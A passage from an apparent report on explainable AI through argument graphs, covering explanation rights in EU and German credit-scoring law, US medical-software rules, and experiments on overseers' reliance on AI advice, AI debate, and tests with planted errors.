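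On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to show how far different data would have changed the result.

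To see what an argument graph could contribute, suppose the operator had used a QBAF with DF-QuAD and offered a contract whenever the claim "offer the contract" had a strength of 0.5 or above. The claim starts at 0.5, and the scores below are invented.

| Argument | Base score | Strength of the claim without this argument |
|---|---|---|
| Against: an unpaid bill | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Against: several credit applications last year | 0.3 | 0.40 |
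| For: a long credit history | 0.4 | 0.14 |

With all three arguments, the claim ends at 0.34, so the operator refuses. Sending the customer this table and the DF-QuAD formula would repeat the mistake that the judges described. But the operator can use the table to explain in a few sentences that an unpaid bill and several credit applications counted against her, and that her long credit history counted for her. Without the unpaid bill she would have got the contract, but fewer applications alone would not have been enough. She can then challenge the bill if it belongs to somebody with the same name.

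This seems to fit the judgment well, but the operator could have given much the same explanation without arguments, by rerunning any scoring program with the bill removed and reporting the new result. For an opaque model, that test may even be safer than an argument graph fitted afterwards, which may describe a procedure the company never applied.

Arguments add more when one reason cancels another. Suppose the customer had disputed the bill, the supplier had withdrawn it, and the credit agency had rejected the withdrawal because it listed the wrong account number. A statement that the result would have been different without the bill leaves out this exchange. A dispute tree would show the customer that she needs to get the account number corrected.

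### Trade secrets and the SCHUFA cases

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal how their product works. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company must give any information it claims contains a trade secret to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). National law may not automatically exclude the customer's right to an explanation whenever a trade secret is involved. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

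Germany's Federal Court of Justice dealt with the same objection on 21 October 2026, in four cases against the credit bureau SCHUFA. The claimants had received letters in 2023 listing their stored data, the scores SCHUFA had sent to its customers, and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults or length of credit history. They wanted to know more about how SCHUFA had reached the scores. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the written judgments that SCHUFA won all four appeals and that the cases went back to the appeal court in Dresden.

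The reasons were less favourable to SCHUFA than the result. When a score was decisive in a company's choice to accept or reject a customer, SCHUFA must disclose how it rates each kind of data and the relative weight of each rating. It cannot refuse just by calling its method a business secret. The judges named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers. But the Dresden court has to check whether each score was decisive, and the claimants have to rewrite two requests that were too vague. The judges also doubted whether the right covers a general score that SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves.

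A QBAF suits the duty to explain the weighing because it can show how much each argument influenced the result. In the phone example, the operator could tell the customer that the unpaid bill had more than three times the effect of the credit applications, measured by removing each in turn. The operator could disclose the exact base scores only to the authority or court. Whether this would satisfy German judges is uncertain, and a competitor who collected enough of these explanations might be able to estimate the scores anyway. Trade secrets are much less of a problem for a public body that applies published law.

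### Medical software in the United States

US law approaches explanation from the other side. Nobody has to explain anything to the patient, but the developer of a program that can explain itself to a doctor may avoid regulation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
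2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or guidelines.
3. It gives its recommendations to health professionals, not to patients.
4. It enables those professionals to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. For the fourth condition, it looks for a plain description of the program's logic, its underlying data and its test results, along with a note of any missing patient information. Software for urgent decisions is unlikely to qualify, because the doctor has no time to review this information.

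An argument graph meets much of the fourth condition. In the joint pain case, the doctor can check the kidney rule, the laboratory result behind it and the two notes against the file. The graph does not show which trials support the kidney rule or how often the program's advice has been right. If a language model wrote the arguments, some premises may have no source, and a doctor cannot independently review those. Even a good explanation cannot make up for failing another condition. CONSULT, the British system for stroke survivors, would fail the first and third conditions in the United States because it analyses heart traces and advises patients directly.

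### Checking the duties one by one

The table compares what an argument graph can supply with what an organisation has to add.

| Duty | What the graph supplies | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 | the facts that counted, how they counted, and what would have changed the result | the source of the data, plain wording, the consequences for the person |
| GDPR, Article 22 | a definite premise, attack or weight to contest | a person with the authority to change the decision, and a legal basis for automating it |
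| AI Act, Article 13 | output that the deployer can trace to its reasons | measured accuracy, known risks, performance for particular groups |
| AI Act, Article 14 | the objections to a recommendation and the replies | evidence that overseers read them and notice errors |
| AI Act, Article 86 | the main reasons behind the system's output | what the employee did with that output |
| US exemption | the reasons for a recommendation | clinical sources, test results, enough time to read them |

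A designer can fill some of these gaps by adding information to the graph. The designer can link each premise to the record it came from, with the date and the person who entered it, and can note whether each base score came from an expert, a statistic or a language model. The program can then include the source in its explanation, so that the phone customer learns which supplier reported the unpaid bill.

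Other gaps arise outside the graph. If a bank employee sees the program's arguments but refuses a loan for a reason of their own, a faithful account of the program's reasoning would misinform the applicant about the decision. Article 86 covers the decision as well as the system, so the bank would have to record the employee's reason too, perhaps as a further argument. Article 14 has a similar limit. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that it divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers. A provider can supply a warning and a clear graph, but has little control over how many cases the deployer gives each employee to review in a day.

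### The claim that argumentation fits best

Prajescu and Confalonieri argue that argumentation is the method best suited to meeting both the technical and the legal requirements. They compare it with three alternatives. An explanation by example shows similar cases, but leaves people to work out the principle connecting them. An explanation by rules states the principle, but helps little when no rule covers the case or when unranked rules conflict. A hybrid explanation combines rules with example cases, but few researchers have studied this approach for law, perhaps because the two are hard to integrate. Arguments can also include both cases and rules, and can show which of them the other side disputed. Some frameworks also attach a value to each argument, such as customer protection or fairness, and an attack fails if the court ranks the attacked argument's value higher. The losing side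 can then see from the explanation which value took priority.

They also read the AI Act as favouring systems that are transparent by design over explanations added afterwards. Article 13 is more permissive. It requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and the instructions have to describe a system's means of explaining its output only "where applicable". An opaque model with good tools for interpreting it might therefore comply.

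One of Prajescu and Confalonieri's examples shows how easily an argument graph can give a false impression of rigour. A publisher accuses a blogger, Bob, of unlawfully using extracts from a new book. Bob answers that he named the book and its author, and that he used brief extracts for criticism. Each answer attacks the publisher's claim. The publisher replies that the extracts gave away the main plot points, which defeats the second answer. Prajescu and Confalonieri conclude that the publisher wins under the preferred semantics. But nothing in their graph attacks Bob's first answer, so no admissible set can contain the publisher's claim. The publisher's other arguments also defeat Bob's claim that he acted lawfully, so a program that evaluated this graph would accept neither side's main claim.

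The mistake is probably in the arrows. As they describe the Italian rule, the use is lawful only if Bob both names the source and uses the extracts for discussion or criticism. The two answers should therefore attack the publisher's claim jointly, as facts do in some of the database methods described earlier. Once the publisher defeats one answer, the joint attack fails and the publisher wins, as intended.

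In another example, about a driver who hit a pedestrian, they report one preferred extension, in which the driver is at fault, and treat it as the winner because it is the largest. But there is a second preferred extension, in which the driver reacted as well as possible and the program accepts neither side's claim about fault. The first does not win by being larger, because an extension is preferred if it cannot be enlarged, whatever its size.

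These slips do not refute the case for argumentation, and the explicit graphs make them easy to find. A solver would have caught both errors in the evaluation, although only someone who knows the copyright rule would have noticed that the two answers belong together. The slips do weaken the claim that argumentation can satisfy the law better than other methods. The EU court has suggested that a simple account of what would have changed the result may be enough, and many methods can provide that. For a credit score with a few independent factors, a company can probably comply more cheaply without arguments. The case for using arguments is stronger where rules have exceptions and the person affected has already raised objections that somebody had to answer.

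### What an explanation could have changed in the Dutch benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, or *toeslagenaffaire*, is a common example of why people need explanations. The tax authorities' risk model was biased against people with dual nationality. Many of the innocent families who had to repay benefits had low incomes. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

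Suppose the model had used explicit arguments, including "the applicant has a second nationality, so the risk of fraud is higher". Officials, lawyers or the data protection authority could have objected to that argument as soon as they saw it, and removing it would have changed the result for every later applicant. The officials who reviewed flagged applications could also have seen why the model had selected a family. In fact they did not know why, so they could check only the family's paperwork.

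This would have worked only if someone with the power to change the model had looked at the arguments. The families might not have had a right to see them, because an official reviewed the flagged applications and the authorities could have argued that the decisions were not solely automated. Removing nationality from the arguments might not have removed the bias if the model had also used facts correlated with nationality, such as income or neighbourhood.

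The risk model selected families for scrutiny, but the authorities demanded such large repayments because they read the law strictly. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the authorities reclaimed the whole benefit for the year, even when the missing amount was small. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019.

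An argument graph would have represented it as a rule that if part of the parents' share is missing, they have no right to the benefit and must therefore repay all of it. A parent could have objected that the demand was out of proportion to the error. But as long as the courts gave the strict rule priority, the program would have rejected that objection and explained the rejection faithfully. The graph would have shown parents and their lawyers that the outcome depended on this one priority, which they could then have attacked in court, but it would not have given them a reason to expect to win before the court changed its mind.

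## Testing whether the arguments help the overseer

An overseer is the person, such as a doctor, judge or case worker, who must approve, correct or reject a system's conclusions. In the Dutch benefits scandal, the officials who reviewed flagged families could not see why the program had selected those families. Showing overseers the arguments for a conclusion should help them notice mistakes, but only experiments with people can establish whether it does.

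### What to measure

Suppose a program advises on 100 yes-or-no treatment decisions and is right on 80 of them. One doctor always follows the program and gets 80 right. Another follows it in 72 of the 80 cases where it is right and overrules it in 10 of the 20 where it is wrong, and so gets 82 right. Accuracy barely separates the two doctors, although the first catches none of the program's errors and the second catches half. Two further measures show the difference:

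- **Over-reliance** is the share of the system's wrong conclusions that the person follows, here 100% for the first doctor and 50% for the second.
- **Under-reliance** is the share of its correct conclusions that the person rejects, here 0% and 10%.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance in this way or in more detail. The simple rates do not distinguish a doctor who gave in to bad advice from one who would have made the same mistake alone. Researchers therefore often ask for one decision before showing the advice and another afterwards. They can then count how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who started out right resisted wrong advice.

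Asking people for a decision before they see the advice can also change the result, because committing first is known to reduce over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis list it among the few measures that helped. If a hospital tests a system this way but shows doctors the advice immediately in daily use, the doctors may over-rely on it more than they did in the test.

A test also needs to record how long the overseer takes, because an explanation that helps catch one more error may not be worth ten extra minutes per patient. It should compare how accurate the overseer and program are as a pair with how accurate each is alone. If the program alone is more accurate than the pair, the overseer's changes introduce more errors than they fix.

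### Why satisfaction and trust are poor substitutes

Asking people whether they liked an explanation is easier than finding out whether it helped them make better decisions. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) criticises evaluations of AI in the UK justice system for relying on self-reported time savings and satisfaction. None of the studies it reviewed examined the effects on people whose cases had gone through an AI-assisted process.

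Confidence can rise while accuracy stays the same. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to solve puzzles by choosing the missing picture in a pattern. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and then an explanation of it, and could change their answer after seeing each.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
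|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved people's accuracy but not their confidence, while the explanation raised only their confidence. A questionnaire at the end would therefore have made the explanation look more useful than the answer.

Trust ratings have a similar problem. Raees and Papangelis note that a person may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them. High trust is also desirable only if the system deserves it, and a rating does not measure whether it does.

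### Argument graphs against plain text

*GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people make better decisions when they see an AI's reasoning as a graph. A language model wrote the reasoning for each answer as a graph of premises, intermediate conclusions, supports and objections. One group saw the graph, with shortened text that expanded on request. The other saw the same content as text with headings and bullet points, so only the presentation differed.

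The 204 participants each answered 15 questions, first alone and then after reading the reasoning. About half got verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects from a list of clues. The others got picture puzzles like those in Cohen and colleagues' study. In five of the 15 questions, the reasoning led to a wrong answer. The table shows how the group with graphs differed from the group with text. The first two rows are in percentage points, and the third is in points on a rating scale.

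| Measure | Verbal puzzles | Picture puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong reasoning | 14.4 lower | no significant difference |
| Replaced a wrong answer with the right one | 12.7 higher | 23.3 lower |
| Satisfaction | 0.76 lower | 0.74 higher |

In both kinds of puzzle, people preferred the format that helped them less, so a designer who chose by user satisfaction would have picked the wrong one each time. On picture puzzles, graphs also made people reject correct reasoning 18.6 percentage points more often.

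On verbal puzzles, graphs helped only on the hard questions, where they reduced over-reliance by 19.9 points. They also seemed to help mainly people who said they enjoy thinking hard, although that finding comes from splitting already small groups. An overseer who is tired or has many cases to review might gain less.

Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to how well the graph fits the problem. In a verbal puzzle, the reader can check the step in each box of the graph against the clues, but in a picture puzzle, the reader first has to turn the boxes back into shapes and positions. If this explanation is right, argument graphs should suit laboratory results and guideline rules better than medical scans.

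These graphs resemble the ones in earlier sections, but no program computed which arguments were accepted. Most direct tests of formal argumentation have not measured whether it helps an overseer. Hecham and colleagues had students read dialogues about a knowledge base, then tested whether they could predict the program's next answer. Correct predictions show that a student understands the program, but a student can predict a wrong answer without noticing that it is wrong. It is therefore still unclear whether computing the accepted arguments helps an overseer more than a well-drawn map does.

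### The best support depends on the task

Cohen and colleagues also compared several kinds of support in two larger experiments. In both, they chose questions so that the AI was right on exactly six out of ten. The first again used picture puzzles, with 100 people. Those without AI got 24.6% right, and those with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Accuracy with AI did not differ significantly whether the AI's answer came alone or with a written explanation, a heat map of the picture, or probabilities for each option.

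A simple rule was more accurate than any of these groups, at 69.5%. It accepted the AI's answer when the AI strongly favoured one option and otherwise kept the person's answer. The researchers calculated this accuracy afterwards from one group's answers, so the rule still needs testing on new data. The result suggests that deciding which cases need a person's judgement may sometimes help more than explaining every case.

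The other experiment gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools.

| What people saw | Followed correct AI answers | Corrected wrong AI answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

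Only the group given the language model's explanations scored higher than the AI's own 60% accuracy. People in the other three groups would have done better on average by copying every answer the AI gave. Even in the best group, people left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

The gain in accuracy is clear, but the gain in catching errors is less certain. Each group saw 80 wrong answers in all, and the groups corrected 38, 29, 28 and 22 of them. If the answers are treated as independent, differences this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Cohen and colleagues report a much stronger result, but they give the same test statistic for error correction as for accuracy, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from people following correct answers more often.

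### Persuasive explanations and access to evidence

An explanation can also sound convincing without giving the reader anything to check. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge from a short profile whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw an AI's prediction. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

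The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. Neutral explanations made people follow the AI more often than the prediction alone did. In an exploratory analysis, much of this increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, which would explain why accuracy did not rise. People who saw the extremely persuasive version took longer to decide, even though timing began only after the whole explanation had appeared.

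These results fit the contrast between logic questions and picture puzzles. A reader can check each step of a logical explanation against the question, but can't tell from reading an explanation whether a particular student will pass. The student's profile was already on the screen, so the explanation mostly added a reason to agree with the prediction.

In fact-checking, the reader can compare the AI's conclusion with documents. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 208 people judged eight claims each. An AI called each claim true or false and stated how certain it was. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. Everyone could click to open the two documents behind the verdict. Participants then chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

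Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. The type of explanation had no significant effect on either rate. Participants named the documents as a basis for 67.8% of their decisions, more often than any other source of information. Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helped people judge the AI, and participants' comments support this. But the experiment could not measure the effect of that access because it had no group without the documents.

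The experiment did show that explanations can partly replace reading. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. This saves time if the explanation is accurate, but if it misreports a document, fewer people will notice the error. An argument graph carries the same risk, since a doctor who reads the premise "kidney result: poor" may not open the laboratory report. A system can reduce the risk by showing the relevant line of the report next to the premise.

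Participants also looked for clues to reliability that were missing. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated documents with statistics as more credible. If an argument graph does not name the sources of its premises, overseers may judge the premises by their style.

### Showing the evidence without a recommendation

In all these experiments, people saw reasoning or a prediction that favoured one answer. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Tim Miller, 2023) proposed an alternative called evaluative AI, in which the system shows the evidence for and against each option but gives no recommendation, and the person decides. Miller was concerned that once people see a recommendation, they tend either to accept it or to dismiss it without weighing the alternatives.

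For the patient with the painful joint, such a system would list the anti-inflammatory drug, another painkiller and waiting for a second blood test as options. Paracetamol's failure would count in favour of both drugs, the kidney result against the anti-inflammatory, and the patient's pain against waiting. The doctor would see these reasons before starting to favour any option.

In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues tested evaluative AI and scored each finding by weight of evidence, the Bayesian method described earlier. Participants who saw the scored evidence made more accurate decisions than those who got a recommendation, and relied less on the AI when it was wrong. They also ignored the AI slightly more often when it was right. The results are encouraging for evaluative AI, but the study did not test argumentation.

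Yin and colleagues propose weighted QBAFs as a foundation for evaluative AI, which they treat as a problem of ranking options. They list principles that a good ranking should satisfy. For example, if two options have equivalent evidence against them, the one with all the other's supporting evidence and more should not rank lower. In their medical illustration, an antiviral and an antibiotic tie at 0.40, and a bronchodilator, which opens the airways, gets 0.31.

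A tie leaves the doctor with a real choice, but a ranking with a clear winner looks much like a recommendation. Yin and colleagues say that the ranking expresses the system's preferences and is not a final decision, but a busy doctor may not make that distinction. An experiment could present the same arguments with the ranking visible, with the ranking hidden until the doctor has chosen, and with no ranking. If doctors over-rely on a visible ranking as much as on an ordinary recommendation, the method has lost its intended advantage.

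### Debate before a less informed judge

Another way to present both sides is to have two language models argue for opposite answers in front of a less knowledgeable person. Researchers hope this will let people supervise systems whose work they cannot check directly, since each model has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

The best-known early success is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). A judge had to answer a question about a story the judge had not read. Two models with access to the story argued for different answers and quoted from the text, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

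That seems to contradict Marusich and colleagues, but nobody argued against the explanations in their study. In a debate, better arguers can also be better at exposing a false claim, and the marked quotations gave judges evidence they could rely on. An argument graph can provide the same kind of support if each premise links to a passage the program has checked.

Debate doesn't always help. Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that human-written arguments for two competing answers did not improve judges' accuracy on hard reading questions, even with a second round of replies. Rahman and colleagues tested debates about COVID-19 claims in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). Judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser. The gain was about 15 points for judges with mainstream views but only about 5 for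 sceptics. Prior beliefs therefore limit how much a debate helps, and judges in real disputes may hold such beliefs too.

Language models can also act as judges, with mixed results. Scottish Legal News' *Study* reported in June 2026 on an experiment from Maynooth University and University College Dublin in which two models argued opposite sides of a real appeal and a third decided it. Every major model tested was open to persuasion. Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* says the appeals came from Ireland, England and Wales, and the United States, and that at least one human judge had dissented in each. The researchers defined persuadability as a tendency to agree with certain arguments or advocates regardless of the merits.

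The legal cases were close, a genuine quotation rarely settles such cases, and the judges were not human. The experiment is still a reason for caution about replacing human judges with models to test debate cheaply. It also suggests having each debater argue both sides of the same case in trials with human judges. If the same debater usually wins whichever side it takes, the judges are responding to skill more than to the merits.

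### When a good explanation discourages an appeal

The people affected by a decision also oversee it, since an appeal can reveal a mistake. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, describes research from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin on how explanations affect this oversight. The researchers asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group got an explanation of how the AI worked, another got an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

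On a seven-point scale, the intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with an explanation of the process and 4.33 with an explanation of the outcome. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22. The researchers attribute most of the effect on trust to people feeling that the court respected them. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia similarly found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that people see AI judges as less fair than human ones, and that the gap narrows when the AI's decisions are easier to interpret.

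The press release presents the fall in appeals as a benefit for courts, and it is one if the rulings are right. Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases and 100 of those rulings are wrong. If explanations lower the appeal rate from 30% to 25% for both correct and wrong rulings, the courts avoid 45 appeals against correct rulings, but five people with a good case give up. An explanation that helps people judge their own case should lead to fewer appeals against correct rulings and more against wrong ones.

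The reported comparison cannot show whether this happens, because it varied the explanation but not the quality of the ruling. A test would need four groups, covering correct and wrong rulings, each with and without an explanation. What people say they would do about an imagined ruling may also differ from what they do when an appeal costs money and takes months.

Argumentation could help if it shows people what they can dispute. The customer whose phone contract was refused could see that an unpaid bill was the reason, and she would know whether the bill was hers. A general account of how the credit program works might reassure her without helping her notice a mistake. But a well-organised set of arguments can also look more thorough than it is, so a test has to include bad decisions with convincing explanations.

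### A test with planted errors

A designer can find out whether arguments help overseers by putting known errors into them and counting how many the overseers catch. The test below uses closed or invented cases, so that a planted error cannot harm anyone:

1. Experts choose 20 cases on which they agree about the right decision and check that the arguments are sound.
2. The designer plants one error in each of five cases, so that the program's advice becomes wrong.
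3. The designer randomly assigns overseers to see the bare recommendation, a short list of reasons in plain text, or the argument graph. The graph and the list have the same content, and everyone can open the case file.
4. Each overseer makes a final decision on every case and marks any premise, attack or weight that seems wrong, or describes what is missing.
5. The designer records the accuracy of the decisions, over-reliance, under-reliance, errors caught, false alarms and time.

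An error counts as caught only if the overseer identifies it. An overseer who rejects wrong advice on a hunch has made the right decision, but that doesn't show that the explanation helped. False alarms also matter, because an overseer who objects to everything would catch every error.

The participants should be the people who will use the system, because a doctor may spot a missing objection that an online volunteer would not. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices.

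The errors should cover the different parts of a graph. In the joint pain case under DF-QuAD, each of these errors would raise the drug from 0.454 to above the threshold of 0.5 and so reverse the advice:

| Planted error | Strength of the drug | How the doctor could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| False premise: a normal second blood test that never took place | 0.770 | look for the test in the file |
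| Missing reply: nothing states that the nurse's note is in the wrong file | 0.704 | read the name on the note |
| Missing attack: the kidney argument has no arrow to the drug | 0.800 | know that the drug can harm weak kidneys |
| Wrong weight: the failed paracetamol scores 0.9 instead of 0.5 | 0.662 | compare the score with the agreed one |

The designer should report the results for each kind of error separately. A graph may make it easy to find false premises but not missing replies, and an average over all errors would hide that weakness.

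The test needs enough people to produce a clear result. Suppose overseers catch 40% of the errors with a plain list and the designer hopes for 60% with a graph. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting that difference needs about 94 encounters with an error in each group, if the encounters are independent. But answers from the same person tend to be alike. With five errors per person and a correlation of 0.2 between that person's results, each group needs about 170 encounters, or 34 overseers. Detecting an improvement from 40% to 50% would take about 140 overseers per group, which is difficult if they must be specialists.

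Errors in a quarter of the cases may also make people more suspicious than they would be at work, where a good program might be wrong once in fifty cases. A hospital or court could follow the experiment with a longer trial in which overseers know that planted errors will occasionally appear among closed practice cases, but not when. If the share they catch falls over the weeks, people have stopped checking the arguments, even though the arguments may still be clear.
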